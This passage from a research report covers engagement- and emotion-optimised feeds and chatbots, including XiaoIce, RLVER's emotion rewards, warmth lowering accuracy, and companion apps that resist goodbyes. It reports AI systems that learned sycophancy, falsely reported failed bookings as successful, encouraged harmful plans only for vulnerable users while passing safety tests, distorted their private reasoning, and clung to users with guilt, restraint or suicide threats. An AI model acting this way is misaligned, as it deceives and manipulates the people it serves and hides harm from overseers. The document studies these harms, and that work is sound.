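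The result supports the 2014 study's claim that changing a feed can change what people feel as well as what they write. It is weaker evidence for emotional contagion, because someone who gets angry at a stranger's contempt for her party is reacting to an insult and isn't necessarily catching the stranger's mood. The Facebook study also found effects of about the same size for positive and negative emotion, while Piccardi and colleagues found no effect on positive emotion.

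They found no significant change in time spent on X, reposts or likes either. In an exploratory analysis, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. If that holds generally, the anger is closer to a side effect of ranking for engagement than a way of increasing engagement.

The study excluded people who saw little political content, and all participants used X in a desktop browser. In a commentary quoted by EurekAlert!, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that findings about one platform may not hold for another, or for the same platform four years later.

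### Longer experiments

Two larger studies ran for longer than a week. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on some issues. Switching in either direction had no significant effect on wellbeing.

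*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month test of five alternative ranking algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 users. One algorithm ranked insults and moral outrage lower, and another added news from reliable sources. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell slightly, by 0.027 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing, measured with statements such as "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits". They also found no significant effect on answers to a question shown in the feed, which asked whether reading it that day made people feel "angry, sad, or disgusted", though few people answered.

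The two studies are evidence against the idea that reordering a feed for a few months has a large effect on the average user's wellbeing. They do not contradict the earlier results, because a general question about wellbeing can miss brief anger that has passed by the evening. The studies were also too small to rule out an effect the size of Facebook's. Detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations took about 310,000 people per comparison, and only 3,739 people completed the final survey for Stray and colleagues. The researchers could change feeds only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones.

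The alternative algorithms, all designed to do good, also made people's reported experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from two of the five algorithms, one that added news and one that inserted posts challenging political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that people may dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that the new posts may have replaced ones users valued.

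## Chatbots trained on engagement and on emotion scores

A chatbot writes each reply for one user and gets that user's reaction within seconds, whereas a feed can only choose among posts that people have already written. Developers have tuned chatbots' replies to raise engagement and, more recently, a score for emotion. Microsoft spent years adjusting XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, to make conversations last longer. In 2025, researchers at the Chinese internet company Tencent trained a language model to raise a score for the mood of simulated users.

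### XiaoIce

Microsoft launched the chatbot XiaoIce in China in May 2014. By July 2018 it had 660 million users in five countries, according to *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018), by Zhou, Li and colleagues on the Microsoft team. They describe their goal as a companion that people form long-term emotional connections with. The team gave XiaoIce the character of an affectionate 18-year-old girl because most of the users they considered desirable, those who didn't swear or bully, were young women.

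They measured success by conversation turns per session, the average length of a chat. They calculated this average over one to six months to discourage tricks that only work in the short term. For example, a bot that keeps asking "what do you mean?" can prolong a single chat, but few people come back to it.

The team described conversation as a Markov decision process, a formal version of the learning loop in which each reply leads to a new state of the conversation. XiaoIce first chose a skill, such as casual chat, recommending songs or comforting the user, from a collection that grew to 230. That skill then chose the reply. Ideally, these choices would maximise the expected number of turns.

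The state had four parts:

$$s = (Q_c,\, C,\, e_Q,\, e_R)$$

$Q_c$ is the user's message, rewritten to make sense on its own, so that "I don't like him" becomes "I don't like Ashin", a singer the two had been discussing. $C$ is the conversation so far. The "query empathy vector" $e_Q$ records the topic, what the user wants from the message, his mood and opinion, and a profile with his age, gender, interests, job and personality. The "response empathy vector" $e_R$ describes, in the same terms, the reply XiaoIce should give. The software derived it from $e_Q$ with hand-written rules and added XiaoIce's fixed personality.

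XiaoIce then gathered hundreds of candidate replies, mostly from databases, and a ranking program scored them partly on how well they matched $e_R$. By 2018, 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations.

The ranking program learned from examples that people had labelled 0, 1 or 2. A 0 meant that the reply would probably end the conversation, a 1 that it would keep the conversation going, and a 2 that it was empathetic, delighted the user and would drive the conversation on. In one example, a user has a stomach ache. "Exercise is good for your health" scores 0, asking whether she has been drinking hot water scores 1, and "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" scores 2. The scale does not separate empathy from prolonging the chat, though they differ in this case, because the question about hot water at least concerns her stomach.

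The team trained XiaoIce to comment on users' photos by rating comments on how often users had responded to them, instead of using human labels. This part of XiaoIce therefore learned directly from engagement. Adding the photo-commenting feature doubled the number of turns per session in conversations that contained images.

Microsoft's engineers tested each change on some of the users, compared the results and kept the changes that worked. They did not train the system as a whole by reinforcement learning.

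The first version averaged 5 turns per session. The third averaged 19 in August 2015 and the fourth 23 a year later, and the average stayed there until at least July 2018. Conversations between people averaged 9 turns in the team's own study, and sessions with digital assistants such as Siri had 1 to 3. Whatever made the chatbot's conversations long was mostly in place before the empathy module described above, which came out only in July 2018. In a test on the social network Weibo, the module made no significant difference to turns per session. The number of active users there rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months, but Zhou and colleagues give no figure for a comparison group.

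One part of XiaoIce that did lengthen conversations was a program that changed the subject when a user seemed bored, which added half a turn on average. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a man says he is bored and is going to bed. XiaoIce brings up a song, he stays to listen, and he later accepts an offer to remind him about concert tickets.

XiaoIce's longest recorded conversation lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and ran to 7,151 turns. Zhou and colleagues warned that users might become addicted to a personality more perfect than any real person's. They limited sessions to 30 minutes and wrote that XiaoIce could suggest going to bed to someone who started a long chat at 2 a.m. These rules overrode the objective but did not change it, so every extra turn still counted as a gain.

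Microsoft spun XiaoIce off as an independent company in July 2020. Large language models have since made most of XiaoIce's components unnecessary, because a single network can now write every reply and developers can train it on any score they can compute.

### A simulated user with a mood

Developers often train language models in mathematics and programming on "verifiable" rewards, where a program checks whether the answer is right and the model learns from the result. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), short for "reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards", applied this idea to comforting people. Its rewards came from a user simulator, a language model that plays the part of a user so that another model can train without people.

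A training conversation runs as follows:

1. A language model invents a character with a name, age, job, hobbies and way of speaking, and then a background story about something that is troubling the character. It also gives the character a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting sincere praise, and works out which kinds of reply would lift or lower the character's mood.
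2. The model in training, which knows none of this, replies to the character's opening message.
3. The simulator analyses the reply: what it was meant to convey, whether it suits the hidden intention, and what the character thinks and feels about it. It then adds between −10 and +10 points to an emotion score that runs from 0 to 100.
4. The simulator writes the character's next message in a tone that fits the new score.
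5. The conversation ends when the score reaches 100 and the character says goodbye, when it falls to 0, or after ten turns. (An appendix gives the limit as eight.)

The reward for the whole conversation is the final score divided by 100:

$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

where $e_T$ is the emotion score after the last turn, $T$.

Lena, an invented character, is a designer whose colleague has presented her work as his own. Her hidden intention is to be praised for what she did, and her score starts at 40.

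| The model's reply | Change | Emotion score |
|---|---|---|
| Advises her to write to her manager | −6 | 34 |
| Says that this sounds hard | +2 | 36 |
| Praises her for staying calm in the meeting | +9 | 45 |
| Praises her for having kept dated drafts | +8 | 53 |

If the conversation stops there, the reward is 0.53. Suppose that in a second attempt the model praises her from the start and she finishes at 74, for a reward of 0.74. Training then makes the second kind of conversation more likely. Writing to her manager might have done Lena the most good, but it lowered the model's reward, which depends only on her feelings during the chat.

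### What the training achieved

Wang and colleagues wrote 500 such scenarios for training and 100 for testing. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tried two training algorithms. GRPO runs each scenario several times, here four, and compares each conversation's reward with the group average. The average for Lena's two conversations would be 0.635, so the first would count as below average and the second as above. PPO runs each scenario once and compares the reward with a second network's prediction.

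They also trained each version with and without a reasoning step, in which the model writes out a plan before it replies. The Sentient Benchmark score is the average final emotion score. A conversation succeeds if the score reaches 100 and fails if it ends below 10. The last column gives the average score in a separate test of everyday chat.

| Model | Score | Success | Failure | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
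| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO with reasoning | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO with reasoning | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 51% | 4% | 80.9 |

The best version nearly matched GPT-4o, a far larger model from OpenAI, on emotional support. Its score fell only slightly on a mathematics test, from 77.8 to 76.6, and rose slightly on a programming test.

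The reasoning step added 17.5 points with PPO but only 3.7 with GRPO. Wang and colleagues found that models without it tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you". They conclude that GRPO is steadier and that PPO can reach a higher peak. The evidence for a higher PPO peak is thin, because in a sample of 30 test conversations that they followed during training, GRPO with reasoning reached 83.8 and PPO with reasoning reached 79.7.

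Training also changed how the model tried to help. At first it offered structured solutions, which mostly lowered the simulated users' mood. It came to praise and empathise much more, and rarely gave advice. By the end of training with PPO and reasoning, the advice it did give raised the emotion score instead of lowering it.

### What the emotion score measures

One argument for this method is that transcripts of good counselling are scarce, and a model trained to imitate them learns fixed patterns. Wang and colleagues also argue that their score is harder to exploit than the usual kind of reward, which comes from a network that outputs a number without explanation. Their simulator outputs a reason for every change in the score, and its characters have different goals, so no single tactic works on all of them. Longer replies did not explain the gains. In earlier work, the simulator's scores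 agreed closely with those from an established psychological questionnaire about relationships.

But no people took part in the training, and DeepSeek-V3, a language model, played the users in both training and testing. Some of the 66-point gain may therefore be skill at pleasing DeepSeek-V3. The everyday chat results also suggest this, since the gain there was only 24 points and the trained model finished well behind GPT-4o, which it had almost equalled on emotional support. When the researchers tested the trained model with simulated users who were more reserved and hid their wishes better, its score fell from 79.2 to 59.6. That is still far higher than the untrained model's score on the easier test, so the model learned something that carries over to less forgiving simulated users.

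The word "verifiable" also overstates how well this reward can be checked. A program can check a sum by comparing it with the correct answer, but there is no correct answer for how Lena feels. The simulator's explanation shows only how it arrived at its number. Agreement with a questionnaire is better evidence, but a model trained to raise the score can find replies for which the score and the questionnaire disagree.

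The simulator's instructions define the score as a mixture of emotion and "dialogue participation", meaning whether the character enjoys the conversation and is engaged in it. Engagement is therefore part of the reward. Unlike XiaoIce, though, a model trained with RLVER gains nothing by keeping the user talking, because a fully satisfied user says goodbye.

What satisfies a user depends on the user's hidden intention. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the character wants to hear that she is not at fault. The reward does not account for whether she is, so the model gets a higher reward by agreeing, which trains it to be sycophantic. In another 132 scenarios, the character wants help with self-reflection or a critical analysis of what went wrong, so the model also learns to be critical, but only with people who want criticism.

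In the training prompt, the model's goal is "to improve your friend's mood or to make your relationship with them closer". These goals can conflict. Suggesting that a lonely student call her sister might cheer her up without bringing her closer to the chatbot, while telling her that nobody else understands her might bring her closer but leave her worse off. The reward would not reliably distinguish between these replies, because it covers only a short conversation and the harm from the second reply would come later.

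Some of what the researchers count as empathy is also untrue when it comes from a machine. Their "deep empathy" category, whose use rose about eightfold in the best model, includes telling a story from one's own life. One example they gave the program that sorted the replies is a supporter recalling crying under the quilt in the last year of school. They do not report how much of the rise came from such stories.

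### Emotion as one reward among several

A chatbot that books hotels has a job besides pleasing its user, which makes it possible to see what an emotion reward does to the rest of its work. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained such a system with a reward they call the "emotion advantage". The system writes several replies to the same message, and a simulated user reacts to each. A positive reaction counts as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. The reward compares each reaction with the others:

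$$r_i = \frac{m_i - \bar{m}}{\sigma}$$

Here $m_i$ is the value of the reaction to reply $i$, and $\bar{m}$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of these values over all the replies. If an angry customer's reactions to four replies are −1, −1, −1 and 0, the average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the last reply scores about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. The system is rewarded for calming the customer even though she is not pleased. RLVER's reward, by contrast, depends on how happy the user ends up.

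Feng and colleagues compared this reward with one for completing the task, and with a weighted sum of both:

| Training | Tasks completed | User sentiment (−1 to +1) | Errors in stating facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emotion or reinforcement learning | 54.4% | 0.327 | 1.69% |
| Emotion reward only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Task reward only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

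When trained with the emotion reward alone, the system made simulated users happiest but did its job worst, because it could please them with replies that left out information or made it up. With both rewards, it completed the most tasks and sentiment still improved. In a repeat of the experiment with a different language model, however, the emotion reward alone raised task completion from 47.2% to 49.8%.

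Paid volunteers also used the system and rated their mood after the conversation. The average rating was slightly higher for the version trained on both rewards (4.22 out of 5) than for the version trained without the emotion reward (4.05), with about a hundred ratings for each.

### Warmth and accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) provide the most thorough evidence that making chatbots warmer can make them less accurate, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. Then they trained five language models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

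The warm models gave more wrong answers to questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their error rate rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points overall and 8.6 points on medical questions. The Oxford Internet Institute's page of the same title (2026) gives the example of asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models explain that this is a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response" and discuss how it could help.

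The gap in errors between the warm models and the originals depended on what else the user wrote. It widened most, to 11.9 points, when the researchers added a sentence expressing sadness. When the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap was 11 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and deference towards the model narrowed the gap to 5.24 points.

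Any retraining might damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. The loss therefore seems to come from the warmth, although the two styles may differ in other ways. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

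This doesn't prove that RLVER made its model less accurate. RLVER rewards a result instead of teaching a style, and Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warm has the same effect. But RLVER's good mathematics scores are little reassurance, because the warm models in the *Nature* study also did about as well as the originals on mathematics. Their accuracy fell on other kinds of question, most of all when the user was sad or mistaken. Wang and colleagues did not report testing their model on such questions.

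Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two explanations. In the human writing that models learn from, kindness often goes with softening the truth, and people who rate chatbots' answers may prefer warm ones to correct ones. They propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. The hotel-booking results give some support to the first remedy, since adding a task reward there removed most of the damage, but a task reward is easier to define for a booking than for a conversation about someone's marriage.

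### Users who can be exploited

Developers can also train a chatbot on ratings from its own users, such as the thumbs-up button. These ratings come from real people instead of a simulator, and collecting them costs almost nothing. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model might learn from such ratings. For safety, the users in this study were also simulated, and some were designed to reward bad behaviour.

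They started with Llama-3-8B, a small model with safety training that behaved well in nearly all of their settings. In each round the model talked to simulated users, collected thumbs up or down, and was trained towards the replies that had earned approval. Within a few rounds it had learned to:

- encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or use violence, if those users liked encouragement;
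- tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, or talk them out of the trip so that the failure didn't matter;
- leave out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful, because users who went ahead gave better ratings afterwards;
- agree with users' political views, however extreme.

Williams and colleagues reran the therapy conversations with a mixture of users, of whom as few as 2% could be won over by a chatbot that urged them to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The model learned to recognise that minority and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A company that checked a random sample of conversations would see mostly good behaviour, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration.

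Vulnerable users were easy to recognize in the experiment. Their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and these were exactly the users the researchers had set up to reward harmful replies. Real people are harder to sort, though a real companion app has months of conversation to draw on. The result shows that a chatbot can learn in training to identify such users even when they are rare and nobody intends it to, but not how many of them exist.

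Williams and colleagues had trouble preventing this. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes left behind subtler manipulation. When the researchers let the trained models reason in private, the reasoning was often distorted to justify whatever had earned approval. This weakens one hope for RLVER's reasoning step, that a reader could check the model's plan to see whether its motives are good.

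Companies have had related trouble with real users: in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had become too sycophantic.

RLVER rewards a model for working out what a particular user wants to hear, which is close to the skill that caused the harm here. A good friend needs the same skill, and RLVER's simulated users were not designed to reward harm. But the skill can do harm if nothing stops the model from giving people what they want when it is bad for them, and RLVER's reward contains no such check.

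### Later methods

Researchers have since tried to improve the reward, mostly by fitting it more closely to the individual. *Echo-N1* (2025) notes that people often cannot say what kind of empathy they need, so its method infers this from their recent chats, and a trained judge scores the replies. *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (2026) has a language model write new scoring criteria for each user. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, object that existing methods keep the same criteria throughout a conversation, although someone who needs comfort at the start may need a plan by the end. Their criteria change as the conversation develops. *EmoLLM* (2026) argues that most emotion rewards give little guidance for reasoning across a whole conversation, because they judge single replies or rely on rules of thumb.

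These changes would help in a case like Lena's, where a good friend might offer praise first and then suggest the letter to her manager. They also give a model more precise information about what each user responds to, and the model in the feedback experiment exploited that kind of information.

*PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that scores each reply from three perspectives rather than the user's alone. These are the supporter's (whether the feeling is understood and expressed), the user's (how the reply comes across), and a bystander's (the quality of the exchange as a whole). The scores are combined with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one score is low. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of only 0.18, so a high score from the user can't make up for a very low one from the bystander. In a blinded study, people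 preferred the resulting model 70% of the time, though people can also prefer sycophantic replies.

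## Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Some real products closely resemble the invented companion that made a tired user feel guilty about logging off. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what companion apps do when a user says goodbye. Julian De Freitas, of Harvard Business School, had earlier found that AI companions make people less lonely, and he wanted to study their downsides too. Goodbyes are useful to study because the user has just said she wants to leave, so it is clear when an app works against her wishes.

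The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched three sets of real conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found at least one in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, 11.5% of those with the wellness app Flourish, and 11.8% of those from the loneliness research. Among the longest conversations, the share was over half. This may be partly because the researchers searched whole conversations, not just the endings, so longer ones had more messages in which an expression could appear.

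### An audit of six apps

For the audit, the language model GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four rounds of small talk with a companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers recorded the companion's reply. They ran this exchange 200 times on each of six popular apps. No human users took part, although the paper's abstract calls the 1,200 goodbyes "real farewells".

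Two of the authors then sorted the replies. They counted six tactics as emotional manipulation:

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out (FOMO) | "I took a selfie today… Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
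| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on with the previous subject | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz used at least one of them in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish used none. The researchers expected this and had included it as a contrast, because it is a mental health app from a public benefit corporation, which is legally committed to a social purpose. The often quoted figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%. The abstract gives 43%, which does not match the paper's counts.

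The most common tactic, a reply such as "You're leaving already?", is also one of the mildest. Calling this manipulation takes some judgement, because a friend might say the same thing out of politeness. In a later experiment, though, people rated all five kinds of reply they were shown, including this one, as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

### What 14 times more engagement means

De Freitas and colleagues then ran three experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot that the researchers had built on GPT-4. The researchers then told them to send a goodbye. Jessie answered either with a friendly farewell or with one of five tactics, all those in the table except ignoring the goodbye. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. On average, they did the following after Jessie's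 reply:

| Jessie's reply | Seconds | Messages | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| FOMO | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

The claim that manipulation raised engagement "by up to 14×" comes from the number of messages sent in the FOMO group. On average, people in this group sent 3.37 more messages than those who received a friendly farewell, an increase of between 14 and 15 times the baseline of 0.23. The baseline is low because people normally leave once their goodbye is returned, and at least three-quarters of the friendly-farewell group sent nothing more.

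FOMO added about three messages and 82 seconds to a 15-minute session, making it 9% longer. A single user would hardly notice, but a company might, because the extra time adds up to about 23,000 hours over a million goodbyes.

### Why people stayed

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty or entertained Jessie's reply had made them feel. The researchers used these ratings to test which feelings explained the extra engagement. Curiosity explained it when Jessie's reply used FOMO. Anger explained the extra messages and words under all five tactics, but not the extra time, probably because angry people sent short retorts. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of it, although 15 minutes with Jessie may be too short for guilt to develop.

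People gave these ratings after they had finished, so those who stayed may have inferred from staying that they were curious. The second experiment, with 1,160 people, gives firmer evidence that people did not stay for enjoyment. Among those who had chatted for 15 minutes, FOMO raised average curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but average enjoyment was 57, compared with 58 after the friendly farewell. FOMO also worked just as well after five minutes of chat as after 15.

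The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite. One participant, whose arm the chatbot had just "grabbed", offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Others were less patient ("Are you threatening me?"). Much of what the experiment counted as engagement was therefore people trying to leave a second time. In the FOMO group, however, everyone sampled showed curiosity, typically by asking Jessie what the one more thing was.

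These people were being paid, and were leaving because the researchers had told them to. A user who has to get up early might ignore such a message, but someone who has confided in the same companion for a year might find that much harder.

### The tactic that costs nothing

Manipulation can also drive users away. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange with an imaginary companion app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after restraint, 70 after emotional neglect and 60 after pressure to respond. People who read the manipulative replies were also more inclined to warn others about the app.

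The wish to quit after premature exit (48) or FOMO (43) did not differ significantly from the wish to quit after a neutral goodbye. FOMO, the tactic that had kept people longest, therefore seemed to do the company no harm. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are bad at detecting such manipulation. His data seem to support this only in part, since readers did rate FOMO as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye but did not hold it against the app.

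The ratings measure what people said they intended to do after reading one message, not whether users cancelled subscriptions. But if real users react the same way, only the cruder tactics will hurt companies commercially. In Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas advised companies to reconsider the tactics, or to "consider maybe only using some of them". A company that took the second option would keep using messages that appeal to the fear of missing out (FOMO).

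### Sixteen people in love with a chatbot

Longer relationships are harder to study by experiment. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. Some had used companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, and others had used general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

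Many of the companions acted needy. When a man told ChatGPT he was tired of studying, it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A woman who meant to delete Replika after her exams had second thoughts because of its farewell. Another woman's AI boyfriend blocked her whenever they argued. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day, and she then had to pay for more.

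The worst case involved a Character.AI user whose companion insulted her and objected to the dress she planned to wear to a party. When she tried to break up with it, it threatened to kill itself. A user of the platform had modeled the character on a mentally ill figure from a book.

Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which they define as interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interests instead of their own. The idea extends the older term "dark patterns", which covers tricks such as an opt-out button labelled "No, I like paying full price". The boyfriend who led to a paywall fits the definition well. The suicide threat fits less well, because it left the user afraid to try an AI relationship again, which did not serve the product's interests.

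A sample of 16 people can show that something happens but not how often. One suicide threat among 16 users would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 30% even if they had been a random sample, which they were not. The researchers recruited them partly by approaching people who had posted about their relationships and, according to *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a related paper on the participants, by advertising in online communities devoted to companion apps. Participants also chose which chats to share. Some of them valued their companions. One autistic man thought his was well worth $40 because it helped his mental health. Another participant's companion encouraged her to go out and talk to people, though it added that she would always have it.

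### Designed, learned or copied

Chen and Hiniker write that these systems "are designed to hold onto" their users. De Freitas and colleagues are more cautious, listing developers' instructions and the effects of training as possible causes for others to investigate. Researchers cannot identify the cause from chats alone, because the same clingy sentence could come from an instruction, from training on engagement, or from imitation of the human writing in the model's training data.

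Some of this behaviour must be designed. A language model cannot charge for messages or send notifications to a phone unless someone has built those functions, and one participant's companion sent her notifications asking why she was with another man. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) describes other design choices that encourage attachment, such as human-like avatars and customisable personalities. Flourish's clean record shows that an app can let people leave. It doesn't show that the other companies chose to make their apps resist, because Flourish also differs in its purpose, its characters and perhaps its underlying model.

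Training on engagement could produce the same behaviour without anyone asking for it, as with the invented companion. But the audit gives some evidence that these apps had not been optimised to keep users from leaving. Premature exit and emotional neglect made up about half of the tactics found, yet they kept people for the shortest time in the experiment. A system trained on millions of farewells should have settled on FOMO. (This assumes that tactics work the same way on strangers in an experiment as on an app's regular users, which may not be true of guilt.) Advertising income does not explain the pattern either. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried adverts, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five.

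Imitation would explain the mixture better. People say "already?" when a friend gets up to leave, and jealous lovers are common in novels. The reply "\*Grabs you by the arm\*" follows a convention of online role-play, in which writers put actions between asterisks. PolyBuzz and Talkie, the apps with the highest rates, offer large casts of characters, but so does Character.AI, and its rate was less than half of theirs.

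These explanations can also be true together. A model might learn a possessive line from fiction, and a company might keep the version that produced it after seeing that users stayed longer.

Several tests could separate the causes:

- Researchers could run the underlying model with the same character description outside the app. If it clung to users just as often, imitation or the character would be enough to explain the behaviour.
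- They could compare versions of a model from before and after training on engagement. A jump in the rate would point to learning.
- The instructions given to the model, and the records of tests on users, would show whether staff had asked for the behaviour or had noticed it and kept it.

Outsiders can attempt the first test if the model is public, but companies hold most of the evidence for the other two, and conversations are private. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are therefore studying court documents from cases of alleged harm, along with conversations between chatbots and simulated users, according to *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026).

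### The lawsuits and the sale of Character.AI

Lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal records, but the best-known cases ended before trial. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas (not the Harvard researcher), and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had taken his own life at the age of 14, and she blamed his intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots, as Dupré (2026) recounts in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to go ahead.

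The parties settled this and several similar cases in January 2026, and the courts dismissed them in October. By then, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's review of the court records.

States have also sued. Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders in January 2026, alleging that the product "encourages suicide, self-injury, isolation, and psychological manipulation". It is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). In October, Kentucky made further allegations public, including that chatbots had advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves, as Horwitz (2026) reported in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. No court has yet ruled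 on these claims. They mostly concern what chatbots told children, which is a different and graver matter than delaying a goodbye.

Character.AI has added safety measures since the 2025 conversations in the Kentucky case. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour and could not. The company's chief executive, Colin Adams, says that its users' safety "has remained a priority".

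Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 December it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the buyer of the app, the brand and the AI models, for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

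The buyer would also get the chat histories, so that users can continue their conversations. These histories record what millions of people have confided and how they responded to each reply, which is the data a system would need in order to learn how to keep users from leaving.

Regulators objected to the sale on privacy grounds. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the standard contract for bidders left out all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set for handling the data. Later in November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale. They said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

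Character.AI now says it will not transfer any accounts of users under 18. The bankruptcy court, which has to approve the sale, scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the deal around the end of the month.

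## A trial of chatbots that seek a relationship

The goodbye experiments lasted one conversation each, and the interviews with people in love with a chatbot had no comparison group. To learn how a friendly chatbot affects people over time, researchers have to randomly assign people to different chatbots and follow the participants for weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this with about 2,000 British adults. Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI.

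They wanted to know the effects of relationship-seeking, in which an AI presents itself as a person-like partner and tries to deepen a bond with the user. It might joke, simulate emotion, claim to have lived through things, or reveal more about itself as the days go by. Suppose a user mentions a quarrel with her sister. A relationship-avoiding chatbot might list some ways to resolve a disagreement. A relationship-seeking one might reply that it knows how much this hurts, and that it has been thinking about her since yesterday. (Both replies are invented.)

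### Friendliness as a dose

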